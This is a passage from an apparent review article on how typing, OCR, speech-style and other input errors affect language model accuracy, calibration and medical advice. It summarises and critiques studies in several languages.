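- The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, 1 for the right option and 0 for the other. It rises from 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.
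- The negative log-likelihood is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the right option. It rises from 0.11 to 0.51, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so it punishes confident mistakes severely.

A third measure, expected calibration error, compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The team sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and found the gap between the average confidence in each group and the share of correct answers. If a model is 80% confident in 100 answers and 70 of them are right, the gap is 10 points. The error is the average gap across the groups, weighted by the number of answers in each.

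The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood worsened for all six models as the number of edits grew. When Qwen3-32B chose the most plausible continuation of a text, light keyboard typos raised its accuracy from 86.88% to 88.13%, a difference of two questions out of 160, but its negative log-likelihood worsened from 0.388 to 0.456.

Calibration error didn't follow a clear trend, partly because it is an average and can hide changes at particular confidence levels. Among answers that Qwen3-14B gave with 40% to 50% confidence, 50.9% were right on clean text but only 33.6% on heavily altered text. Answers were most likely to flip from right to wrong when the top two options had been close on the clean text. A system that passes low-confidence answers to a person would catch many of these errors, but it would need a higher confidence threshold for badly typed messages.

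The team also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not its choice of answer. A constant fitted on clean questions improved all three measures on altered ones too. The spell checker LanguageTool recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points of accuracy at the higher level.

### Japanese: one wrong key, a different word

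Most people type Japanese by spelling out the sounds in Latin letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. When words sound alike, the program offers several candidates. For example, typing "sanka" can produce the word for "participation" or the word for "oxidation".

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) simulates errors at both steps of Japanese input: typing a word in Roman letters and choosing from the candidates offered by the input method editor (IME). If the typist enters "sanak" instead of "sanka", the IME produces 三亜k, a nonsense string that shares no characters with the intended word. Choosing the wrong candidate produces a real word with the wrong meaning.

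One experiment added typos to 10% of the eligible characters or words in 384 multiple-choice questions, with at least one typo per question. The answer choices had no added typos. Eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters averaged 60.9% accuracy on the original questions.

| Error | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two letters swapped before conversion | −4.7 points |
| A wrong letter before conversion | −6.7 points |
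| The wrong word among those that sound alike | −0.4 points |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 0.0 points |
| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | +0.1 points |

Scores fell most on everyday knowledge questions, by 10.9 points with swapped letters and 11.7 points with wrong letters. If those questions are short, a single garbled word may remove much of their information.

The small effect of wrong homophones is surprising, because they change the meaning. In one example, "as of 2024" became "2024 original sin", since the words for "currently" and "original sin" sound the same, and a model still answered correctly. Context probably helps in such cases. But the 0.4 points may also understate the harm, because the program could swap only words on a fixed list of homophones and altered 10% of those it found. The fourth error also can't change questions that contain no English words.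 Several models had the same score on the everyday questions with and without these errors, as one would expect if many of the questions had hardly changed.

The simulated keystroke errors may be harsher than real ones. The program replaced a consonant with any other consonant and a vowel with any other vowel, regardless of where the keys are on the keyboard. A typist also sees the converted text before confirming it and would often notice a string like 三亜k.

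### Korean: errors inside a syllable

Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into square blocks of one syllable each. The block 감 (gam) consists of ㄱ (g), ㅏ (a) and ㅁ (m), each with its own key. A typing error can therefore turn one block into another valid block, or break it and leave loose letters.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) applied five kinds of error to 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean exams. It altered 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question, or of the spaces when testing missing spaces, and left the answer choices unchanged. It also compared these errors with a Korean collection of 729,755 real errors. The third column of the table gives the average loss across four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters and all five error rates. The last column gives each kind's share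 of the real keyboard errors. The shares add up to more than 100% because one error can belong to several kinds.

| Error | Example | Average loss | Share of real keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 감 → 검 | 3.3 points | 39.5% |
| Missing final consonant | 감 → 가 | 3.8 points | 19.6% |
| Repeated letter | A loose extra letter beside the block | 1.4 points | 12.9% |
| Missing space | Two words run together | 0.2 points | 43.5% |
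| Letters out of order | 가 → ㅏㄱ | 4.2 points | 3.9% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the error rate rose. The largest single drop was 10.0 points, for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean–English model from LG.

The five kinds cover 96.2% of the real errors, which include mistakes from voice input as well as typing. This supports the test's choice of errors, but not its use of them in equal proportions or in a quarter of all syllables, so it is weaker evidence of realism than Lee and Lee take it to be. Weighting the losses by how often people make each error lowers the average from 2.6 points to roughly 2.1, because the most common error, a missing space, is almost harmless and the most damaging, letters out of order, is the rarest.

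Correcting the text first didn't work well. A Korean grammar corrector repaired some letters that hadn't combined into syllables, but it missed typos that formed valid syllables and sometimes changed the meaning of badly damaged questions. Warning the model that the question might contain typos made little difference either.

Lee and Lee then tried to limit step-by-step reasoning, which takes extra computation, to questions with typos. They trained a small classifier on the values a model computes internally after reading a question. Given one question with typos and one without, the classifier scored the one with typos higher 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, even for kinds of error missing from the classifier's training data. The model reasons step by step when the classifier detects a likely typo and otherwise answers immediately.

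When letters were out of order, this raised EXAONE-3.5-7.8B's accuracy from 41.4% to 44.7%, almost the same as reasoning about every question (44.8%). The gain for Qwen3-4B was only 0.9 points. Across the four models, this shortened the output by about 37% compared with reasoning about every question.

Much of the benefit comes from reasoning in general rather than from repairing typos. Reasoning about every question also raised accuracy on clean questions, and for three of the four models it widened the gap between clean questions and those with letters out of order. To separate the two effects, Lee and Lee compared the classifier's choice of questions with a random choice of the same number, using only questions that all four models had answered correctly when clean. The classifier made almost no difference at the lowest error rate and a difference of up to 2.3 points at the highest. A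 user of a commercial chatbot could not add the classifier, because it needs access to the model's internal values.

### Typos in search queries

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, so a typo can harm both the search and the model's reading of the question. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) studied the two stages separately in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. They put neighbouring-key typos in 10% or 25% of the words in search queries, leaving very common words unchanged, and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

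Typos caused large losses when the models had to answer from memory. The models mostly recovered when they received the correct documents, especially at the 10% rate. The documents probably contain the correct spelling of the word the user mistyped.

In a complete system, the search program may not find those documents. Older search programs that match words coped better with typos than newer ones that compare whole texts as lists of numbers. This may be because a word-matching program can still match the other words in the question, whereas a typo can shift the whole list of numbers. On general-knowledge questions typed into Google, the final answers were mostly better when the search was better.

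### A ready-made typo generator

Each of these teams wrote or configured its own typo program, but Tran's perturber library is a shared alternative. Its "realistic typos" setting covers keyboard slips as well as common misspellings, confused vowels, words spelled as they sound, missed spaces and stray capitals. On the 1,172 science questions mentioned in the first section, this setting lowered accuracy by 2.30 points on average. Stretched spellings such as "sooo" lowered it by 1.88 points, and doubled spaces by 0.34.

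In one published example, the question "Which is a chemical change?" became "hWahc is a chemical change?", and the model's answer changed from frying an egg to crushing a piece of bread. In another, "Whaft best describeSS skin?" changed the answer from "flexible" to "brittle". The garbled words are easy to read, and the error in the first example leaves the key words, "chemical change", intact. Tran chose these cases because the answers changed, so they show that typing errors can change an answer but not how often this happens.

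### Comparing error rates

The studies agree that ordinary typos usually cost a few points, but their percentages don't measure the same thing.

| Study | Typo rate | Text altered | Left unchanged | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 10, 40 or 70 per 100 words | Test questions and passages | Numbers, instructions | 1B–13B |
| Yu and colleagues | 5% or 10% of words | Task text | Numbers, formulas | 4B–32B |
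| Mibayashi and Ohshima | 10% of eligible characters or words | Question | Answer choices | 0.5B–20B |
| Lee and Lee | 5% to 25% of syllables | Question | Answer choices | 2.4B–7.8B |
| Perçin and colleagues | 10% or 25% of words | Search query | Very common words | 7B–8B |

Errors in 10% of syllables affect far more than 10% of words. In a three-syllable Korean word, the chance that at least one syllable is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Where the error rates match, the results are similar. At 10 typos per 100 words, MulTypo lowered French scores by 2.8% to 6.3%, depending on the model family. In the study by Yu and colleagues, typos in 10% of words lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 5.4% and Qwen3-32B's by 1.1%.

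The effect of model size varies across studies. Larger models lost less accuracy in French, but in Korean EXAONE-3.5-7.8B lost more than the 2.4B version when letters were out of order (5.8 points versus 3.5). In Japanese, swapped letters lowered the accuracy of Sarashina's 3B model by 7.8 points and that of its 0.5B model by only 1.9. However, the smaller model scored 35% on clean questions, and guessing would give 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. *LANTERN* (2026), a test of open models on noisy questions, also found no clear link between size and robustness.

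High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee that a model will handle typos well, either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models could identify what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%, but typos reduced its accuracy almost nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5-7B's. Typos lowered accuracy more than lower-case text, missing punctuation or swapped words did.

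### Frontier models

Few published tests cover frontier models, and those that do lag behind the newest releases. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, alongside open models. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by about 2%.

The same study also reports larger losses, averaging 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5 over six multiple-choice tests, but these figures don't measure the effect of typos alone. They average the loss from the most harmful word-level edit on each test, and the edits also included splitting words, joining them and adding spaces. The open models lost 7.08 to 9.42 points by the same measure, so the two commercial models had no clear advantage. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the result may not hold at its stronger settings.

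Zhu and colleagues measured the much larger losses of GPT-5.4 under random typos, described in the previous section, on only 100 questions from each of four tests. With reasoning off, the model lost 9.3 points to neighbouring-key errors, or about 37 of 400 answers. That is too many to be due to chance, but a sample of this size gives only a rough idea of how much more accuracy the model loses to typos with reasoning on. The older GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, fell from 90% to 70% on school mathematics when the team swapped letters in 10% of the words.

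The contrast with Claude Opus 4.5 may be partly due to differences in the questions. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of their altered questions, and three experts also labelled some of them. Of the cases judged, 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer. As noted earlier, the same may not be true of Zhu and colleagues' mathematics problems.

For Korean, Lee and Lee also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times the size of the largest model in their main experiment. Both models still lost more accuracy from errors inside syllables than from missing spaces.

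## Typing and OCR errors compared with other input noise

Besides misspellings, prompts can contain speech recognition errors, grammatical mistakes, or an old conversation left above a new question. Two studies tested character errors and some of these other faults on the same questions. The first concluded that OCR errors do more harm than speech errors, and the second that speech does more harm than typing errors. Their conclusions differ mainly because the first study imitated the words a speech recogniser gets wrong, while the second rewrote whole questions the way people talk.

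### Five kinds of noise in 1,000 questions

Wang and colleagues made noisy copies of 1,000 MMLU questions and gave them to ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. These models are long outdated, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

| Noise | How the team made it |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Ran a small recogniser, Whisper-Tiny, on over 1,000 hours of recordings, then trained a language model to imitate its mistakes |
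| OCR | Replaced one to three characters in a word with look-alikes |
| Grammar | Trained a language model on grammar-correction examples in reverse, so that it turned correct sentences into faulty ones |
| Typing | Mixed keyboard slips, common misspellings and random letters in equal shares |
| Irrelevant content | Added one exchange from an unrelated ShareGPT conversation |

The team took the look-alikes from a software library's table of easily confused characters, which they expanded from 12 groups to 36. The OCR errors are therefore simulated rather than taken from a scanner's output.

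The first four kinds of noise each came in four strengths. For OCR and typing errors, the team made the noise stronger by altering more words. For speech, it sorted the recogniser's transcripts into four groups by word error rate, with 80,000 examples in each, and trained a separate error generator on each group. The generators did not exactly match the error rates of their groups. The mildest group of transcripts had error rates below 10%, but the mildest speech version had 17.2% of its words wrong.

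Mistral answered 50.4% of the clean questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy on the noisy ones, with the word error rate in brackets.

| Noise | Mildest | Second | Third | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 46.6% (17.2%) | 46.4% (19.7%) | 46.9% (23.7%) | 44.3% (31.5%) |
| OCR | 47.2% (5.4%) | 46.8% (14.9%) | 43.9% (24.7%) | 45.3% (35.0%) |
| Grammar | 47.5% (6.8%) | 48.0% (9.8%) | 49.1% (15.4%) | 47.5% (21.7%) |
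| Typing | 48.8% (5.3%) | 46.7% (14.7%) | 44.6% (25.0%) | 42.4% (35.1%) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that OCR errors lower accuracy more than speech errors do at similar word error rates. Mistral's results support this at only one noise level. When about a quarter of the words were wrong, OCR errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and speech errors by 3.5. When around 15% to 17% were wrong, the two lowered it by nearly the same amount. At the highest noise level, speech errors lowered it by a point more than OCR errors did, even though fewer words were wrong.

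Chance could account for much of this. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If two runs were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so a gap of 3 points is weak evidence. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that, because the runs share their questions. Still, accuracy rose 1.4 points when the share of words with OCR errors increased from 24.7% to 35.0%, which is hard to explain except as chance.

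There is stronger evidence that grammar mistakes do the least harm. They never lowered Mistral's score by more than 2.9 points, and at a rate of about 15% they lowered it by 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 for OCR errors and 3.7 for typing errors. Typing errors did less harm than grammar mistakes only at the lowest rates. However, the study tested grammar mistakes only up to a rate of 21.7%, so it has no comparable result for typing errors at 35.1%, which lowered the score by 8.0 points.

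Wang and colleagues suggest that models cope with bad grammar because their training text is full of it, and cite their survey of 500 ShareGPT inputs, described in the first section. But the survey also counted typing errors, so familiarity alone cannot explain why typing errors did more damage. A simpler explanation is that many grammar mistakes leave every important word intact. One altered question, "From whom Darwin got the concept of Earth's old age?", is clumsy but clear.

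Irrelevant dialogue did more harm when nothing marked where it ended. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 3.8% (apparently percentage points) when the old exchange appeared as a separate chat turn, and by 7.5% when it was pasted straight into the question. The second case resembles what happens when a system looks up documents and inserts the wrong one into the prompt.

### Correcting the question first

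The team also tested a "re-pass", in which a model corrects the question before Mistral answers it. The table shows Mistral's accuracy with three correctors on the clean questions and some of the noisy ones.

| Questions | Uncorrected | Corrected by ChatGPT-3.5 | Corrected by Mistral | Corrected by Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.4% | 50.8% | 46.6% | 45.1% |
| Speech errors, 31.5% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
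| OCR errors, 24.7% | 43.9% | 48.9% | 46.9% | 44.2% |
| OCR errors, 35.0% | 45.3% | 45.9% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| Grammar mistakes, 21.7% | 47.5% | 49.7% | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| Typing errors, 25.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% | 47.6% | 44.1% |
| Typing errors, 35.1% | 42.4% | 47.4% | 44.3% | 42.3% |

Rewriting the questions with ChatGPT-3.5 improved results in all 16 noisy conditions, by 2.8 points on average, and did no harm on clean questions. Rewriting them with Llama-2 helped in only one noisy condition. In one published example, Llama-2 tidied up the first sentence, about a firm moving a factory from the United States to Brazil, but deleted the second, which asked how the move affects the two countries' output.

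Mistral's own corrections raised its accuracy on noisy questions by an average of 1.2 points but lowered it by 3.8 points on clean ones. (The paper prints one of the gains as a loss of 1.4 points, but the accuracies beside it rise from 46.6% to 48.0%.) If a service corrected every message this way, it would need about 76% of messages to be noisy just to break even:

3.8 / (3.8 + 1.2) = 0.76

In the ShareGPT survey, a little over 40% of inputs had some kind of fault. At that rate, self-correction would have lowered Mistral's overall accuracy unless the service could first identify the messages that needed correcting.

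Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, to repair noisy instructions, but it often misinterpreted them.

### HIVE: typing against speaking

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* presents a larger comparison. Its test suite, HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), has six operators that imitate typing errors and eleven that imitate spoken input. An operator here is a program that makes one kind of change to any question. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from six tests:

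- three sets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K and two newer sets modelled on it)
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs
- the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions

With five repetitions, this came to about 550,000 generated answers.

The operators change only the wording of the question. They leave answer choices and program code alone, and the typing operators also skip numbers, so that the correct answer stays correct.

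HIVE's main measure is a relative loss. For each test, the team divides the accuracy on altered questions by the accuracy on clean ones, then takes the geometric mean of the six ratios:

relative loss = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₆)^(1/6)

Apart from the averaging over six tests, this is the performance drop rate defined earlier.

| Typing operator | Example | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter | paper → pazer | 5.9% |
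| Neighbouring key | paper → paoer | 5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | sheets → sehets | 2.8% |
| Extra key struck alongside | pad → pasd | 2.1% |
| Repeated letter | paper → papper | 1.4% |
| Missed space | a week → aweek | 0.9% |

| Voice operator | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Spoken question compressed into textbook style | 24.1% |
| Spoken question tightened, facts in the same order (two different rewriting models) | 7.0% and 8.1% |
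| Conversational question with "um" and "like" removed | 7.6% |
| Conversational question | 7.4% |
| Written question with "um" and "like" added | 4.4% |
| Question phrased as in a prepared talk | 4.1% |
| No capitals or punctuation | 2.7% |
| Numbers written as words | 2.0% |
| Words replaced by sound-alikes | 0.4% |
| Some articles and prepositions dropped | 0.2% |

The team's main results are a mean loss of 3.0% for typing and 9.7% for speech, or about 1.8 and 6.2 percentage points. The speech figure covers only the six operators that start from a spoken version of the question. Compression causes the largest loss of the six, and the other five average 6.8%. The five operators that change a single feature of the written question average 1.9%, less than typing errors.

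Compression also sometimes changed the question. Qwen2.5-7B, used as the judge, rated only 73% of the compressed questions as keeping their original meaning, compared with 89% of the conversational ones and 94% of those phrased like a prepared talk. When the team counted only the questions that passed, the loss from compression fell from 24.1% to 14.9%, and the mean loss for speech fell from 9.7% to 7.4%. This check is lenient. The same model had written most of the spoken versions, and it missed some changes that a person later found.

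### What goes wrong with spoken questions

To see how conversational wording misleads a model, the team examined 20 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in their written wording but not when reworded as speech. In 11 cases the model dropped a fact or attached it to the wrong thing, and in 5 it lost track of the final question. In 3 others, the conversational rewrite had changed the problem's meaning even though the judge had approved it. None of the 20 failures was an arithmetic error.

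One problem states that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and involves two DVDs that people have already played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model calculated the plays left on each disc and added them:

(1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509

The spoken version put the same fact in a long chain of clauses. The model's arithmetic was correct both times, but it misinterpreted this version by applying the limit to both discs together, which gave 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

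Hesitations explain only part of the loss. Adding "um" and "you know" to written questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing them from conversational questions didn't help, with a loss of 4.8 points without them and 4.6 with them. The run-on sentences that remained seem to be enough to cause errors.

Spoken input lowered scores more than typing did only when the model had to work out an answer and write it down. On mathematics and programming tests, it lowered them by an average of 6 to 7 points more, and every model did worse with speech than with typing on every one of these tests. The two multiple-choice tests showed no measurable difference. Memorised problems can't explain the result, because spoken input still lowered scores by an average of 7.1 points on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K. The average loss on GSM8K, which models may have seen in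 training, was 9.0 points.

### How many typing errors a model can absorb

The HIVE team tested two models on three tests, varying the share of misspelt words from 6% to 100% and the number of errors in each word from one to three. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words had an error, then kept falling as the share rose. With an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K was 30 to 40 points lower.

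Several errors in one word were much worse than the same number spread across different words. Putting three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as putting one error in each of 50%. A reader can often use context to work out a word with one wrong letter, but may not be able to if three letters are wrong.

Other results cast doubt on the 12% threshold. In the 2026 experiments with random typos described earlier, Zhu and colleagues misspelt only 5% of the words, with one error in each. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 69.8% to 61.4% when the typos substituted neighbouring keys, and to 54.2% when they swapped characters. These typos could change numbers, which HIVE protects. When a swap changed a number, 77% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it did not. But 33% is far more than HIVE's results would suggest, so HIVE's protection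 of numbers can't be the only reason the two studies differ.

HIVE also compared neighbouring keys with random letters at the same number of errors. Neighbouring keys lowered scores by 3.07 points and random letters by 3.61. The 0.55-point difference just passes the usual significance test, but that test treats five repetitions with the same model as independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is. MulTypo also found that typos did more harm when they ignored the keyboard layout. The team guesses that the QWERTY layout keeps letters that often occur together apart, so a slip to the next key rarely produces a plausible alternative.

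Unlike most of the other studies, HIVE checked how often answers change without typos. It gave the models the same clean questions twice, with random sampling turned off, and 7.5% of the answers still changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The cause is tiny rounding differences when the computer processes questions in batches. These changes mostly cancel out in an average, so they hardly affect the losses above. They matter more in counts of individual changed answers. If 10% of answers change when typos are added, the typos might account for only 2 or 3 percentage points of that.

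### Which tokens survive

The HIVE team attributes the damage from typing and speech noise solely to the loss of the question's original tokens. For each operator, they measured the share of the clean question's tokens that remained after the change and the share of the altered question's tokens that were new.

Across 18 operators, those that preserved more of the original tokens generally reduced accuracy less (the share of tokens preserved had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy). Adding new tokens had a much weaker correlation with the change in accuracy (−0.28). Compression preserved only 52.1% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, while sound-alike substitutions preserved 99.0% and lowered it by 0.3 points.

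Edit distance predicted the drop in score less well. When 15.7% of the characters were different, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. Swapping or doubling letters keeps all the original ones in the text, which may make the words easier to recover.

This last result doesn't fit the token explanation neatly. "Sehets" contains all the letters of "sheets", but a tokenizer will usually split the two words differently, as it does with "pazer" and "paper". Keeping the letters therefore doesn't ensure that the tokens survive, though the study sometimes treats one as a sign of the other. Two other changes lowered the score while leaving most tokens in place. Adding hesitations preserved 94.7% of the tokens but lowered the score by 2.6 points, and moving the question before the facts preserved 95.7% but lowered it by 1.8.

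A correlation across 18 operators can't show that lost tokens cause the damage. Compression, for example, destroys the most tokens, but it also reorders the facts and sometimes changes them.

### Extra training and extra thinking

The team tried to eliminate the performance loss in Llama-3.1-8B through training. They collected the model's correct answers to clean questions, then trained it to give the same answers to the altered versions. They trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. The table shows the results on versions of the questions that the team kept out of training.

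| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean | Conversational | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Large adapter | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Small adapter | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |

The large adapter closed the gap between written and conversational questions mostly by making the model worse at written ones. The small adapter did little harm to clean accuracy but didn't help with speech. The paper concludes that light training cannot remove the harm from altered input in general, but these results cover only speech and don't show whether the method would work for typing errors.

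Thinking before answering was more successful, at least for typos. The team tested Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning on 164 GSM8K problems. On clean problems, thinking raised accuracy from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows by how many points each change lowered accuracy from these levels.

| Change to the question | Loss without thinking | Loss with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter | 7.3 | None measurable |
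| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Hesitations added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Conversational | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Thinking appears to make up for a few destroyed tokens as long as the rest of the question is intact. The team makes a stronger claim, arguing that thinking repairs changes that leave the original tokens in place and fails on those that destroy them. But a random wrong letter destroys the token it lands on, and thinking entirely removed the loss caused by these errors.

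Whether thinking helps may depend more on whether the missing information can be worked out. In a question about pads and sheets, it is easy to see that "pazer" means "paper", but thinking can't restore a fact that compression has removed. This doesn't explain everything, because thinking also didn't help with questions phrased as in a prepared talk, which nearly always kept their meaning.

With only 164 problems, a loss of 1.8 points is about three questions, and the team relies on the ranking more than the exact values. The ranking may not hold for other models. As described earlier, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning on. Its loss on 100 GSM8K problems rose from 4 to 9 points for neighbouring keys and from 15 to 23 for swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues' typos could change the numbers, and a model that reasons carefully from a wrong number still gets a wrong answer. The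 HIVE team's advice that a reasoning model will cope with a typist's errors can therefore be relied on only for errors in ordinary words.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Wang and colleagues compared speech and OCR errors at similar word error rates. HIVE didn't match the rates, and its spoken questions differ from the written ones far more than its mistyped questions do. One of its examples is a 24-word problem about a man's monthly use of paper. The two versions open like this:

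- Written: "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week."
- Conversational: "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper, you know"

The conversational version then runs on to the final question without a full stop, for 33 words in all.

If the conversational version of the problem is scored as a transcript of the written one, it has about 20 word errors, a word error rate of 83%. A single typo in the same problem gives a rate of 4%, and Wang and colleagues' harshest speech noise had a rate of 31.5%. At equal rates, HIVE's typos might well have done more harm than its conversational wording.

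HIVE's sound-alike operator, its closest match to a speech recogniser's mistakes, caused almost no loss in performance. But it makes at most three substitutions per question and leaves number words unchanged, so it alters the text less than a poor recogniser would. Tran also found only a small loss from easily confused words.

The type of test also matters. Wang and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and HIVE found no difference between speech and typing in that format. Their typing errors were also denser, with up to three wrong letters in a word, which HIVE found especially damaging.

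The two results are therefore compatible. A misheard word probably does no more harm than a misspelt one, but rambling or compressed wording can do much more harm than either when the model has to reason. Neither study used recordings of people asking chatbots questions. A language model generated HIVE's spoken questions, and Wang and colleagues used one to imitate a speech recogniser.

### Hesitations, OCR errors and a larger model

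Zhu and colleagues also tested hesitations and, unlike HIVE, found them almost harmless. Even at the highest rate they tested, 30%, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 69.5%, compared with 69.8% on clean problems. Zhu and colleagues put the hesitations where a speaker would naturally pause. HIVE inserted one about every four tokens, sometimes in the middle of a phrase ("how many sheets does I mean, he use"), and made the questions 46% longer in tokens. The difference in the number and placement of hesitations probably explains the different results.

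In a smaller experiment, the same team compared OCR errors with other noise on Llama-3.3-70B, which is much larger than the models in the two main comparisons. They altered 100 GSM8K problems and 100 yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Change | Share of words | GSM8K | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | 88% |
| Sound-alike words | 10% | 93% | 91% |
| Sound-alike words | 20% | 94% | 89% |
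| OCR look-alikes | 10% | 91% | 89% |
| OCR look-alikes | 20% | 93% | 91% |
| Neighbouring keys | 10% | 90% | 89% |
| Swapped letters | 10% | 79% | 89% |

Only swapped letters clearly lowered accuracy, and only in mathematics. At the 10% rate, the results for OCR look-alikes and neighbouring-key typos differ by a single problem, although the paper describes OCR errors as harmless and typing errors as harmful. The gap between OCR errors and sound-alike speech errors is one or two problems, too small to show which is worse.

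### Rewording and padding

E-Bench's typing attack lowered win rates more than rewording did, though the attack itself included some rewording. Brittlebench separates typing errors from rewording more cleanly. On the multiple-choice tests where typos and changed spacing lowered scores by several points, Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by a language model lowered them only slightly and occasionally raised the scores of open models. Padding, which is extra text that adds nothing to the question, also had relatively little effect on Claude Opus 4.5.

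This seems to contradict HIVE, in which rewriting did more damage than typos, but "rewording" covers different kinds of change. Language models usually paraphrase into tidy written English, whereas HIVE's rewrites were conversational or heavily compressed. The multiple-choice format may also have hidden some of the harm, as it did in HIVE.

### Typos in patients' messages

Gourabathina and colleagues, whose results on medical advice appear in an earlier section, tested typos separately from eight other changes to patients' messages. The changes fall into three groups:

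- gender: swapping it or removing it
- tone: making the patient sound uncertain or dramatic
- form: typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all capitals or all lower case

The typo program picks 3% of the positions in a text at random and inserts or replaces a letter there. At that rate, about 14% of five-letter words get at least one error (1 − 0.97⁵). In the published example, "past few days" becomes "pastV feWw days", so the errors resemble HIVE's random letters more than keyboard slips.

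Typos changed the models' advice about as often as most other changes, but they were the least likely to reduce the care a patient received. The table gives increases, in percentage points, over the variation between repeated answers to the same clean message.

| Change to the message | Any change in advice about managing at home | Change towards managing at home | Change away from seeing a clinician |
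|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.93 | 6.52 | 3.77 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 4.07 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.15 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.90 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.61 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.95 |
| All lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 3.85 |
| All capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.80 |

The 0.96 for typos is not statistically significant. Lower-case text, which is easy to read, shifted advice towards managing at home five times as much as typos did.

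Press coverage blurred this difference. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, all nine changes made models 7 to 9 percent more likely to suggest that patients look after themselves. That range matches how often, on average, the advice changed in either direction in the paper. The study's most widely reported result on gender, about 7 percent more errors for women than for men, comes from messages with extra spaces, not typos.

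The team repeated the experiment with the models' random sampling turned off. The resulting table shows changed advice in 24.8% of cases with typos and 24.0% of cases with unaltered messages. The table is hard to interpret because the team assumes in the text that the second figure should be zero. Taken at face value, the table would mean that typos increased the rate of changed advice by only 0.8 percentage points.

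MIT News also reports follow-up work in which the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares 7,200 human readings of clinical cases with 28,800 by models, but it alters the patient's gender and the tone and format of the text, not the spelling. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tests advice on how urgently patients need care, changes only gender and tone. There is therefore little published evidence on whether typos would also change a doctor's advice.

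## Errors from real scanners and real typists

Programs made nearly all the errors in the experiments so far. The results apply to everyday use only if real scanners and typists make the same errors about as often. Several recent benchmarks test this for documents by using real OCR output. There is good data on how people mistype in general, but very little on how they mistype when writing to chatbots.

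### From the page to the answer

Scanned documents often reach a language model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The chain has five steps:

1. Layout analysis finds the columns, tables and lines on the page image and decides the order in which to read them.
2. Recognition turns each line into characters.
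3. The system cuts the text into passages and indexes them.
4. When a user asks a question, a search program picks the passages that match it best.
5. The language model reads those passages and writes an answer.

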